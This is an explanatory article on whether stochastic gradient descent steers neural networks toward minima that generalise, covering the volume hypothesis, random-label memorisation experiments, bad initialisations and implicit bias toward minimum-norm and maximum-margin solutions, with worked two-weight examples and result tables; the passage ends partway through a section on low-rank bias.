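# Does stochastic gradient descent favour minima that generalise over minima that overfit?

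## What the question is and the terms needed to discuss it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs agree with a set of labelled examples. Networks in ordinary use often have far more weights than training examples, so a great many settings of the weights fit the examples but produce different outputs for other inputs. Trained networks nevertheless tend to do well on inputs that were not in the training set, which researchers call generalisation. Researchers still disagree about why this happens.

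A large enough network can label 1,000 training photographs of cats and dogs correctly and still label 1,000 new ones in any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ways. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n examples of d numbers each, so 4,000 weights plus one per pixel are enough for these 2,000 photographs. The training photographs alone therefore don't rule out any labelling of the new ones. A labelling chosen at random would be right about half the time, and fewer than one in 10¹⁵⁹ labellings are at least 90% correct. The question is why a trained network's answers on new photographs are not arbitrary.

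### A model with two weights

A model small enough to work out by hand can illustrate most of the terms. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the true rule is x₁ + x₂, so the ideal weights are (1, 1), and the training set has a single example, with input (1, 1) and label 2.

The *training loss* measures how badly the model's outputs miss the training labels, here (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². The *test error* is the error on fresh examples from the same source as the training data. For the fresh input (1, 0), the right answer is 1 and the model's answer is w₁. For a classifier, test error is usually the share of fresh examples it gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues use "generalization error" for the gap between test and training error, which equals the test error when the training error is zero.

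Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 brings the training loss to zero. Both (1, 1) and (50, −48) do this, but on the input (1, 0) the first pair gives 1 and the second gives 50. A model like this, with enough weights to fit its training set exactly in many different ways, is *overparameterised*. Fitting every training example exactly is *interpolation*. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) includes noisy data in the definition, so if someone had recorded the label as 3 by mistake, an interpolating model would output 3.

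A *minimum* is a setting of the weights at which the training loss is at or near its lowest value. Overparameterised models have continuous sets of minima, rather than a single lowest point like the bottom of a bowl. In the example, the minima form a line. According to a theorem in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018), a network with n weights and d training examples usually has a surface of lowest points with n − d dimensions. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, the weights can move in 950,000 dimensions without changing the training loss. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) points out that predictions on unseen inputs may still change along the way. In the example, (1, 1) is a *generalising minimum*, with low error on new data, and (50, −48) is an *overfitted minimum*.

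For classifiers, the term "minimum" has to include weights whose training loss is only near the lowest possible value. The usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in right answers, so in many networks one can lower it forever by scaling up the weights, without changing any of the network's answers. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, give this as a reason not to compare such networks by raw loss. They first check whether a network makes zero errors on its training set.

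### How training picks one minimum

Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. Each step is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ), where θ is the vector of weights, L is the training loss and η is the step size. *Full-batch gradient descent* computes the direction from all the training examples at every step. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) computes it from a small random batch, such as 32 of 50,000 examples. Each SGD step therefore only approximates the direction of steepest descent, and two runs from the same starting weights can end with different weights.

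In the two-weight model, the loss has the same slope in w₁ as in w₂, so every step changes both weights by the same amount. From (0, 0), training ends at (1, 1), the ideal pair. From (3, 0), it ends at (2.5, −0.5), which fits the training example just as well but does worse on new inputs. *Implicit bias* is the tendency of a training procedure to end in some minima rather than others even though they all have the same loss. In *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, Vardi (2022) says that this bias would ideally be described by a function R(θ) such that training ends at the zero-loss weights with the smallest R. In the example, R is the distance from the starting point.

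Whether an implicit bias helps a model generalise depends on how well it suits the data. If the true rule had been 2x₁, training from (0, 0) would still have ended at (1, 1), and the model's output for the input (1, 0) would have been 1 instead of 2.

*Explicit regularisation* is anything people add on purpose to limit overfitting. Weight decay, for example, pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step. In the two-weight model it would slowly erase the difference between the weights, which the training example does nothing to maintain, so even the run from (3, 0) would finish very close to (1, 1). Other common forms are data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples, such as cropped photographs) and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training). Early stopping, which means ending training before the fit gets too close, is a borderline case. Zhang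 and colleagues list it as implicit, but it seems more natural to call it explicit when a person stops the run on purpose to prevent overfitting.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

"SGD favours minima that generalise" can mean that SGD usually ends in such minima, which few people would deny. It can also mean that something in SGD steers it towards them. There are at least three explanations for why SGD usually ends in these minima, and they lead to different predictions.

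*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) argues that networks can generalise even if gradient descent does not favour minima that generalise. Its explanation, now known as the volume hypothesis, is that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise take up far more of weight space than those that do not. The direct test, called Guess and Check, is to draw weights at random until a draw fits the training data. The hypothesis holds for a given network and data set if most of the draws that fit also do well on new data, and fails if they do little better than chance.

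This claim is about the landscape, so its truth doesn't depend on gradient descent. To explain trained networks, it needs the further premise that training ends in a region with probability roughly proportional to the region's size. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, state the strongest version of this premise, in which training reaches weights θ with probability density proportional to ρ(θ)·exp(−L(θ)), where ρ is the distribution of weights before any data and L is the loss. Two settings of the weights with the same ρ and the same loss would then be equally likely outcomes, whatever their test error. They think this version is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that the proportionality holds between separate low-loss regions, while the details of the optimiser determine where training ends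 within a region.

**Gradient descent reaches generalising minima more easily than their volume predicts.** Evidence for this claim has to be a difference between trained networks and random ones. Peleg and Hein use one architecture and one training set to produce one group of networks by SGD and another by Guess and Check. They keep only networks with zero training errors, and leave out weight decay and augmentation. A lower average test error in the SGD group supports the claim. Equal averages are evidence only against a net effect, since two biases could cancel. Peleg and Hein also vary the networks' width and depth, and attribute a change to the architecture if both groups change alike, or to the optimiser if only the SGD group changes.

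Even if SGD favours minima that generalise, the cause could be the noise from small batches, the step size, the starting point, or gradient descent itself. If full-batch gradient descent generalised equally well under otherwise equal conditions, the noise could not be essential.

One hypothesis is that explicit regularisation selects the minima that generalise. Researchers can test this by switching off the regularisers and changing nothing else, as Zhang and colleagues did alongside their better-known experiment of training networks on randomly assigned labels. If the network still fits its training set but now fails on new data, the hypothesis gains support. If the test error barely changes, regularisation cannot be the main reason for generalisation, although it may still help.

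More than one of these claims can be true. Randomly drawn networks might do much better than chance and trained ones better still, in which case volume and gradient descent would both contribute to generalisation. The third claim can also overlap with the first. Weight decay penalises the squared size of the weights, and this penalty has the same mathematical form as a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution ρ centred on zero, so adding it is a bit like changing how much volume each region of weight space is counted as having.

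### Why small differences in width become enormous differences in volume

A square with sides twice as long has four times the area, and a cube with sides twice as long has eight times the volume. In general, a region twice as wide in each of N directions has 2ᴺ times the volume, as Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out for minima in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. A network has one direction per weight, so with 1,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

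Researchers call a minimum flat if the loss around it rises slowly as the weights change, and sharp if it rises quickly, so flat minima have wider low-loss regions. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, observe that the chance of hitting a region in a random search depends on its volume, not its width, so a difference in width that looks slight on a plot of the loss can decide which minimum the search finds. A region that is 1% wider in every direction has about 21,000 times the volume with 1,000 weights, and more than 10⁴³⁰⁰ times the volume with a million.

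The result depends heavily on the assumption that one region is wider than the other in every direction. A region that is twice as wide in ten directions and no wider in the other 990 has only 1,024 times the volume. The calculation also compares just two regions, without accounting for how many regions of each kind there are.

### Total volume and the volume around one minimum

Volume can therefore mean two things. The total volume of generalising solutions is the combined size of all regions of weight space where the model fits the training data and does well on new data. The local volume of a minimum is the size of the low-loss region around it.

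Overfitted minima can be larger individually while generalising minima occupy more volume in total. Suppose each overfitted minimum had 1,000 times the local volume of each generalising one, but there were a million generalising minima for every overfitted one. Measuring minima one at a time would suggest that overfitting is favoured, although the generalising minima would have 1,000 times the total volume. Fan and colleagues allow individual generalising minima to be small, provided that there are many of them.

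Guess and Check samples from the total volume. Studies of local volume start from one trained network and measure how far they can move in random directions before the loss passes a chosen limit. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) define the hypothesis by the total volume and note that Scherlis and Belrose, and Fan and colleagues, study low-loss basins instead. Papers on "the volume hypothesis" can therefore test different versions of it.

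Researchers also use the word "basin" in different ways. Huang and colleagues use it for the low-loss region around a minimum. Scherlis and Belrose use it only for the whole set of weights from which training leads to such a region. This set may be much larger than the region.

### "More numerous" under which prior?

Vardi writes that most of the solutions that fit the training data do not generalise well. The volume hypothesis seems to be the opposite, that most of them do. They can both be right if Vardi is counting distinct functions and the hypothesis is about settings of the weights, because many settings can compute the same function. If both are about settings of the weights, at least one is wrong.

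Infinitely many settings of the weights generalise and infinitely many overfit, so we have to measure how much space each kind fills instead of counting them. In the two-weight model, for example, infinitely many pairs on the line give nearly the right answer for (1, 0), and infinitely many give a bad one. The line has no area, so for models that output numbers we also have to allow small errors on the training data. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) counts a network as interpolating if every training output is within a tolerance τ of its label, and mentions 10⁻⁶ as a typical value. Classifiers often don't need a tolerance, because a small change in the weights usually leaves all their answers unchanged.

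A harder problem with ordinary volume is that it can be infinite for good and bad minima alike, so it can't be used to compare them. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. In such a network, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the function unchanged. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this to prove that in a network with one hidden layer, every minimum sits in a low-loss region of infinite volume, unless one layer's weights are all zero. The proof starts with a small box of low-loss weights around the minimum and rescales it. If the two layers have equally many weights, the rescaled box has the same volume as the original. A large enough rescaling moves it clear of the original, and repeating this gives infinitely many separate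 boxes of equal volume. If the layers differ in size, a single box can grow without limit.

The remedy is to fix a *prior over weights*, a probability distribution for the weights before they are fitted to any data. A region's volume is then its probability under the prior, which is at most 1. Madhow and Wang draw every weight uniformly from a box between −M and M. Scherlis and Belrose favour the distribution used to initialise the network. Pakman and colleagues allow each weight only the values +1 and −1, so a network with N weights has exactly 2ᴺ possible settings, which makes counting possible again.

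The choice of prior can change the answer a good deal. In the two-weight model, call a fit good if w₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and ask what share of the fitting weights is good:

| Prior for each weight | Share of fitting weights that is good |
|---|---|
| Uniform between −10 and 10 | about 1% |
| Uniform between −3 and 3 | 5% |
| Gaussian around 0, standard deviation 1 | about 11% |
| Gaussian around 0, standard deviation 0.25 | about 43% |

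Every row uses the same model, training example and standard of success. The claim that generalising minima are more numerous is therefore incomplete without a stated prior.

Pakman and colleagues make a more basic objection, that volume is "either tautological or ill-defined" as a foundation for explaining generalisation, because whether a solution generalises depends on the new data and not on the training set alone. They would rather start from the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions, and treat large volume as a consequence. The objection seems fair, since knowing that good solutions fill most of the space doesn't explain why they do. But it doesn't rule out measurement, because once the prior, the training set and the source of test data are fixed, the share of fitting weights that generalise is a definite number.

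## Networks that fit random labels, and starting points that lead to bad minima

The current debate began with a random-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They gave every training photograph a random class label, then trained ordinary image networks on these labels with SGD, without changing any settings.

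The networks learned the random labels even though nothing connects a photograph to a random label. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network (one that passes the same small filters over every part of an image), reached 100% training accuracy with 1.6 million weights, and the other networks all got above 99%. On test photographs they did no better than guessing, at about 10%. Training took longer than on the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without being tuned for the task. The CIFAR-10 networks also fitted random labels on images of pure noise, and started to do so sooner than with real photographs.

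Networks that fit random labels contradict one common explanation of generalisation, which is that networks do well on new data because they cannot fit arbitrary labels, so a good fit is a sign that they have found something real. Rademacher complexity is a standard way to make this idea precise. For n training inputs xᵢ and two classes written as +1 and −1, it is the average, over random labels σᵢ, of the best agreement (1/n)·Σσᵢh(xᵢ) that any function h in the model class can achieve. It is near 0 if the models can hardly fit random labels, and 1 if they can always fit them perfectly. By a standard theorem, test error exceeds training error by at most about this amount. For networks that fit random labels, the value is close to 1, so the theorem does not rule out even a test error of 100%.

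The same conclusion follows from the experiments alone. Without regularisation, the small Inception network had a gap between training and test accuracy of 14 percentage points with the true labels and 90 with random labels. The architecture, the number of weights, the optimiser and the photographs were the same in both runs. An explanation based only on these would predict the same gap for both, so the explanation must also involve the labels.

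SGD can reach complicated functions as well as simple ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if SGD could only reach simple functions, the networks would have had high training error on random labels. SGD may still prefer simple functions, so that training ends in a complicated one only when no simple one fits. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls such preferences soft inductive biases, and argues that frameworks from decades ago can explain them, so generalisation never required rethinking. That may be right about some of the older frameworks, but not about those that rely on capacity alone.

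### What weight decay and data augmentation were worth

Zhang and colleagues also trained the networks on the true labels with the regularisers switched on and off. The augmentation for CIFAR-10 was random cropping. All figures are percentages, and a dash means they gave no result for that combination.

| Network | Training accuracy, all settings | Test: crops and weight decay | Test: crops only | Test: weight decay only | Test: neither |
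|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100 | 89.05 | 89.31 | 86.03 | 85.75 |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 100 | – | – | 83.00 | 82.00 |
| Small AlexNet (an older convolutional network) | 99.8 to 100 | 81.22 | 79.66 | 77.36 | 76.07 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100 | – | – | 53.35 | 52.39 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 99.8 to 100 | – | – | 50.39 | 50.51 |

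Cropping added 3 to 4 percentage points to accuracy on new photographs. Weight decay added 1.6 points at best, and in two comparisons the network did very slightly better without it. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using the average and spread of each batch, added another 3 to 4 points. Architecture mattered far more than any of these. Without regularisation, Inception and the network with three hidden layers both fitted the training set perfectly, but Inception was 33 points more accurate on new photographs.

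Regularisation improved test accuracy more on ImageNet. Accuracy was 77.8% with data augmentation, weight decay and dropout together, 73.0% with augmentation alone, 67.2% with weight decay alone and 59.8% with none of them. Even the unregularised network did far better than random guessing, which would be right 0.1% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation. They called it insufficient because networks could fit random labels even with regularisers on. The small Inception network fitted all of them with weight decay and 99.9% with random crops, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge. Regularisation is unnecessary in the sense that networks do far better than chance without it, but it still improved ImageNet accuracy by 18 points.

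The experiment also doesn't show that SGD is the reason networks generalise. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, read Zhang and colleagues as attributing generalisation mostly to SGD, but Zhang and colleagues derive a bias of SGD only for linear models. SGD trained every network in the table, so there is no other optimiser to compare it with. The runs on random labels can't show whether SGD helps either, because every solution that fits random labels has chance accuracy on new data, whichever optimiser found it.

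### Shared patterns before memorised noise

Networks that can memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels might also memorise real data. Arpit and colleagues looked for differences during training between networks fitting arbitrary labels and networks fitting real data.

They trained 100 networks for a single epoch (one pass through the training set), each from a different random start, and recorded how often the networks misclassified each of 1,000 examples. If the networks stored examples one by one, all examples should be about equally hard. With real data, nearly all the networks classified certain examples correctly and misclassified certain others. When the inputs were pure noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. Real images with random labels fell in between, which suggests that the networks found some shared patterns even there.

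Arpit and colleagues also measured how strongly the training loss depends on each example. They computed the size of the gradient of Lₜ, the loss after t steps of SGD, with respect to the pixels of one training example x, ‖∂Lₜ/∂x‖₁. This measures how much a small change to that example would have altered the course of training. On 1,000 real handwritten digits, a few examples had a large influence and most had little. On random data, almost every example had a large influence, as one would expect if the network had to store each one separately.

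They also measured how complicated the learned function was, using what they call the critical sample ratio. This is the share of examples for which changing each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change the network's answer. A high ratio means that many examples lie close to a boundary between classes. The ratio rose during training on all kinds of data, but it ended much higher on noise than on real photographs.

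The order of events was clearest when only some of the labels were random. Accuracy on correctly labelled validation examples peaked before the network had fitted its training set. As the network went on to fit the wrong labels, this accuracy fell and the critical sample ratio rose steeply. Regularisers could also affect the two stages differently. Dropout, especially combined with training on deliberately perturbed images, slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

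*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compared the weights of networks trained on true labels with those of networks trained on random labels. The inner layers had low rank after training on true labels, meaning that their weights act along only a few independent directions. The rank was much higher with random labels.

These results suggest how training could end in a minimum that generalises. If shared patterns are enough to fit the data, the network has little left to memorise once it has learned them. But the results don't separate the effect of gradient descent from that of the architecture. Networks might learn patterns early because many more settings of the weights express patterns than express arbitrary lists of labels, in which case the volume hypothesis would predict the same order. Arpit and colleagues wrote that it was unclear why networks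 find solutions that generalise, and suspected that the networks' layered structure plays an important part.

### Starting SGD from memorised random labels

All the networks so far started from ordinary random weights. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, asked what SGD does from a worse starting point. SGD trivially fails if it starts at an overfitted minimum, because the gradient there is already zero. They took on the harder task of constructing a bad starting point without using any of the true labels. Their method has three steps.

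1. Make several copies of each training image, black out a random share of the pixels in each copy, and give every copy its own random label.
2. Train a network from ordinary random weights until it fits all these labels, or as many as it can.
3. Keep the weights, throw the random labels away, and train on the original images with their true labels.

In the second step, the network has to learn an extremely jagged function, because the copies of an image are nearly identical but mostly have different labels. Using more copies did more damage. The final training set contains only true labels, whereas some other experiments produce bad minima by mixing wrongly labelled examples into the training data.

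In a toy example, Liu and colleagues trained a small network to separate two clouds of 50 points each in the plane. Starting from random weights, SGD found a boundary that left nearly as much room as possible on both sides. When they trained the network on random labels first and then on the true labels, it still classified every point correctly, but the boundary kept needless twists and passed close to some of the points. Adding data augmentation and weight decay straightened the boundary.

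They ran the full experiment with four image networks on four data sets. Plain SGD (without data augmentation, weight decay or momentum) lost up to 40 percentage points of test accuracy when it started from weights fitted to random labels. The following results are for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

| Added to plain SGD | Test accuracy from random weights (%) | Test accuracy from memorised random labels (%) |
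|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| Augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| Weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7 | 94.2 |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| All three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

The most important result is in the first row, where the same network, optimiser and training set gave 84.8% or 56.0% accuracy on new photographs, depending only on where SGD started. So any bias plain SGD has towards minima that generalise was too weak to undo a bad start, at least with the usual step sizes. Even at the bad minimum, though, the network had learned something general from the true labels, since 56% is much better than the 10% expected from random guessing.

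These results are consistent with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that networks starting from ordinary random weights generalise reasonably well without regularisation. ResNet-18 did so here too, and regularisation became essential only when training began from a bad starting point.

Liu and colleagues see the results as evidence that explicit regularisation matters more than people had thought. They argue that it does more than choose between minima. Weight decay and augmentation penalise complicated functions whether or not they fit the data, so they change the direction of training long before it reaches a minimum. This is plausible, but the momentum result is hard to reconcile with it. Momentum penalises nothing and isn't normally considered explicit regularisation, yet it closed the gap almost completely by itself, while weight decay and augmentation each left about 4 points.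 With momentum, each step adds the new gradient step to 0.9 times the previous step, so in a direction where the gradient is steady the steps grow to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times their usual length. These longer steps may have been enough, and Liu and colleagues note that an unusually large step size might also free plain SGD from a bad start.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved, dividing the distance between the starting and final weights by the size of the final weights. Plain SGD moved ResNet-18 by 0.95 from ordinary random weights, but by only 0.21 from weights that had memorised random labels, so in the second case it found a nearby solution that fitted the true labels and stopped there. With all three additions the figure was 12.4, which they take as a sign that the network escaped to somewhere far away. But the distance between two points can't exceed the sum of their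 distances from zero, so a ratio of 12.4 means that the starting weights were at least 11.4 times as large as the final ones. Most of the movement was therefore shrinkage, which weight decay causes anyway.

The strongest version of the premise that links volume to training implies that the starting point makes no difference to test accuracy. In this experiment, it made a difference of 29 points for plain SGD. The volume hypothesis itself could still be true, because overfitted minima might fill only a minute share of weight space. Drawing weights at random would not produce Liu and colleagues' starting point, which took a whole training run on random labels to reach.

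### Other ways to give SGD a bad start

Later experiments confirm the harm. *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024) describes an experiment in which a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits, first with random labels and then for 200 more epochs with the true ones. The longer the network trained on random labels, the higher its final test error.

Label noise can move SGD out of a bad minimum. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) starts from a minimum made by Liu and colleagues' method, with zero training loss and 48% test accuracy. Ordinary SGD cannot leave such a point, because when the loss on every example is at its lowest, the gradient on every small batch is zero and so has no noise. Randomly perturbing the labels during training keeps the gradients noisy. With this change, SGD escaped the minimum and came within 1 percentage point of the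 accuracy it reaches from random weights.

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained networks on 20,000 photographs with random labels, then on a different 25,000 with true labels. Final test accuracy was lower than without the random-label phase, so having to relearn the same images with new labels can't be the only cause of the harm. The later training was faster in some set-ups and slower in others, depending on the scale of the initial weights and the number of random classes.

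Maennel and colleagues trace this to different parts of the network. They prove, for inputs with a Gaussian distribution, that training on random labels makes the first layer's weights vary along the same main directions as the inputs. This alignment depends on the images and not on the labels, so it is useful for any task with similar images. The later layers specialise in the random labels, and many of their units stop responding to new images, which slows further learning. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) reports that the internal features of networks trained on random labels became less informative than those of untrained networks with random weights.

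A short phase of training on random labels can even speed up later learning. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, trained small networks to compute the product of 6 unknown inputs out of 20, where each input is +1 or −1. In a two-layer network, the gradient for the first layer is proportional to the weights of the second, which start out very small, so the first layer learns slowly. In a small sample of N examples, random labels have a chance correlation of about 1/√N with the network's outputs, which is enough to make the second layer grow. The first layer then learns faster once training switches to the true labels. In their theoretical analysis, the random phase ends as soon as the second layer is large enough, whereas Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas continued until the network had memorised all the random labels.

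Training first on a small set of correctly labelled data can also produce a bad start. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18 on 1,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs, then for 160 epochs on all 50,000. The final accuracy was lower than that of a network trained on all the photographs from the beginning, and the gap grew with the length of the first phase. Weight decay was on throughout, so it doesn't always repair a bad start. But the step size shrank by 3% per epoch, to under 5% of its original value after 100 epochs. When Pawlak reset it to the original value at the switch to the full data, the gap disappeared.

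Even random initial weights, set before the network has seen any data, can lead SGD to a minimum that generalises poorly. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied only the overall scale of the random initial weights of a small ResNet. With a small step size and no weight decay, SGD reached over 99.5% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 from every scale they tried. Test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, nearly as big a drop as from starting with weights that had memorised random labels. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 made almost no difference.

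As in the model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the starting weights can permanently affect where training ends when a model multiplies its two weights. Let the output be abx and the loss (abx − y)². With very small steps, a changes at the rate −2(abx − y)bx and b at the rate −2(abx − y)ax. Multiplying a's rate by a gives the same result as multiplying b's rate by b, so a² and b² change equally fast and a² − b² stays constant. If x = y = 1, training from (0.5, 0.5) ends at (1, 1), while training from (4, 0) ends near (4.01, 0.25). Both solutions compute the same function here, but in a larger network such a lasting difference in weights can affect the answers on new data.

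Weight decay of strength λ makes a² − b² shrink in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is the sum of all the step sizes so far. The shrinkage therefore depends on the product λt, and a long run with tiny steps may produce very little of it. Das and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the ResNet. With λt at about 0.94, test accuracy still varied by 17.4 points between initial scales, and at about 4.7 it varied by less than 1 point. With a standard recipe of large steps, momentum, weight decay and augmentation, every network reached about 94.2%, whatever its initial scale.

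Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the random initial network. Their results seem to support a more modest conclusion. From small initial weights, SGD reached 85.0% accuracy with tiny steps and neither weight decay nor augmentation, so it achieved most of the accuracy without the regularisers. The standard recipe added another 9 points and, for the larger initial weights, protected against a bad start.

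## Linear regression and matrix factorisation, where the chosen minimum can be calculated

Researchers can often calculate in advance which minimum a linear model or a product of matrices will reach, whereas they have to train an image network to find out. The calculation also shows how the minimum depends on the starting point, the penalty, the update rule and the way the model is built.

Suppose the earlier two-weight model, with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, now has a single training input x = (1, 2) with target 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits this example exactly. The gradient of the loss is 2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)·(1, 2), so every step adds some multiple of (1, 2) to the weights.

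If training starts at (0, 0), the weights are therefore always a multiple of (1, 2), and the only multiple that fits is (1, 2). If training starts at (3, 0), the output starts at 3 and has to rise by 2. Adding c·(1, 2) to the weights raises the output by 5c, so c is 0.4 and training ends at (3.4, 0.8). On the new input (1, 0), the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 3.4.

### Why training from zero finds the smallest solution

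Of all the pairs that fit, (1, 2) is the closest to zero. Its squared length is 5, compared with 12.2 for (3.4, 0.8). The same thing happens with any number of weights and examples. The gradient on one example is a multiple of that example's input, so a step on any batch adds a linear combination of training inputs to the weights. Weights that start at zero therefore stay in the span of the inputs, which is the set of all such combinations.

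Suppose w lies in the span of the training inputs and fits the data, and w′ is another solution. Their difference v = w′ − w gives zero on every training input, so v is perpendicular to all the inputs and hence to w. By Pythagoras, ‖w′‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², so w′ is longer. For example, if w = (1, 2) and w′ = (3.4, 0.8), then v = (2.4, −1.2), and the squared lengths satisfy 12.2 = 5 + 7.2.

The argument doesn't depend on which examples are in each batch. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, point out that it applies to SGD, full-batch gradient descent and momentum, because all of them only combine gradients and earlier weights. Small-batch noise therefore changes the path the weights take in this model but not the minimum they reach. Training also doesn't have to start exactly at zero. *Implicit regularization of normalized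 gradient descent* (2026) covers starting points anywhere in the span, such as (−2, −4) here, with a small enough constant step.

If the starting weights lie outside the span of the training inputs, gradient descent doesn't change their component perpendicular to those inputs. The starting weights (3, 0) equal 0.6·(1, 2) + (2.4, −1.2). Training raises the coefficient 0.6 to 1 and leaves (2.4, −1.2) unchanged.

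Adding a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss removes this leftover. At the minimum of the penalised loss, (w·x − 5)x + λw = 0, so w must be a multiple of x, and solving gives w = 5x/(5 + λ). This is the only minimum, so gradient descent with a suitable step reaches it from any start. With λ = 0.1, the minimum is about (0.98, 1.96), which nearly fits the example and is close to the smallest solution.

It can take a long time to get there, though. With λ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, each step removes about 10% of the remaining error along (1, 2) but only 0.2% of the leftover. After 100 steps the model has almost finished fitting, but 82% of the leftover remains. Das and colleagues found the same dependence on the total step size in their ResNet.

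If Guess and Check draws each weight in the same model from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the draws that fit are distributed as (1, 2) + z·(2, −1)/√5, where z is also a standard Gaussian. They are centred on the smallest solution, but each has a random leftover. Gradient descent that starts from a random draw of this prior ends with the same distribution, because it keeps the leftover of its starting point. So, assuming that small weights suit the data, gradient descent in linear regression does better than volume alone would predict only if it starts closer to zero than a typical draw. A prior with standard deviation 0.1 would make Guess and Check almost as good as training from zero, but fewer than one draw in 10¹⁰⁰ would come within 0.1 of the target.

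### Classifiers and the maximum margin

A linear classifier predicts the class from the sign of w·x, so only the direction of w matters. Suppose the example (1, 2) now has the class +1 and the loss is e^(−w·x). This loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent never stops adding multiples of (1, 2) to w. The leftover (2.4, −1.2) stays the same size while the rest of w grows without limit, so the direction of w approaches that of (1, 2) from any start.

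With several examples, the limit is the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the smallest vector with yᵢ(ŵ·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example, yᵢ is the class (+1 or −1), and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. The reason is that an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its margin grows. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary contribute, and ŵ is a combination of their inputs.

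The theorem applies to full-batch gradient descent with a small fixed step. It requires data that a linear boundary can separate and a smooth, decreasing loss with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended it to linear networks of any depth and to losses with somewhat heavier tails, and showed that it fails for even heavier tails.

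*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the maximum margin to the smallest-norm solution in regression, since each singles out one of infinitely many ways to fit the data. Weight decay also leads to each of them as the penalty shrinks to zero. For the maximum margin, Soudry and colleagues cite an earlier result that minimising the logistic loss with a vanishingly small penalty on ‖w‖² gives the same direction. Vardi connects the maximum-margin result to generalisation through standard theorems that guarantee low test error for classifiers with a large margin. These guarantees are weaker for data sets where even the maximum margin is tiny.

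The direction of the weights converges extremely slowly. Its error falls only like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. In the example with one data point, a start at (3, 0) is 63° away from the limiting direction. With a step size of 0.1, the weights are still 25° away after a million steps and 13° away after a trillion. A classifier may therefore depend on its starting point throughout any practical training run, even though the theorem gives the same limiting direction for every start. Soudry and colleagues say this slow convergence may explain why classifiers can keep improving long after they have stopped making training errors.

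### Products of weights and the bias towards low rank

Training reaches a different solution to the same regression problem if we write w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂² and train u₁ and u₂ instead. The model can still represent every solution with non-negative weights. With very small steps, u₁ changes at the rate −4ru₁ and u₂ at the rate −8ru₂, where r = u₁² + 2u₂² − 5 is the current error. Each grows in proportion to its own size, and by the time u₁ has grown tenfold, u₂ has grown a hundredfold.

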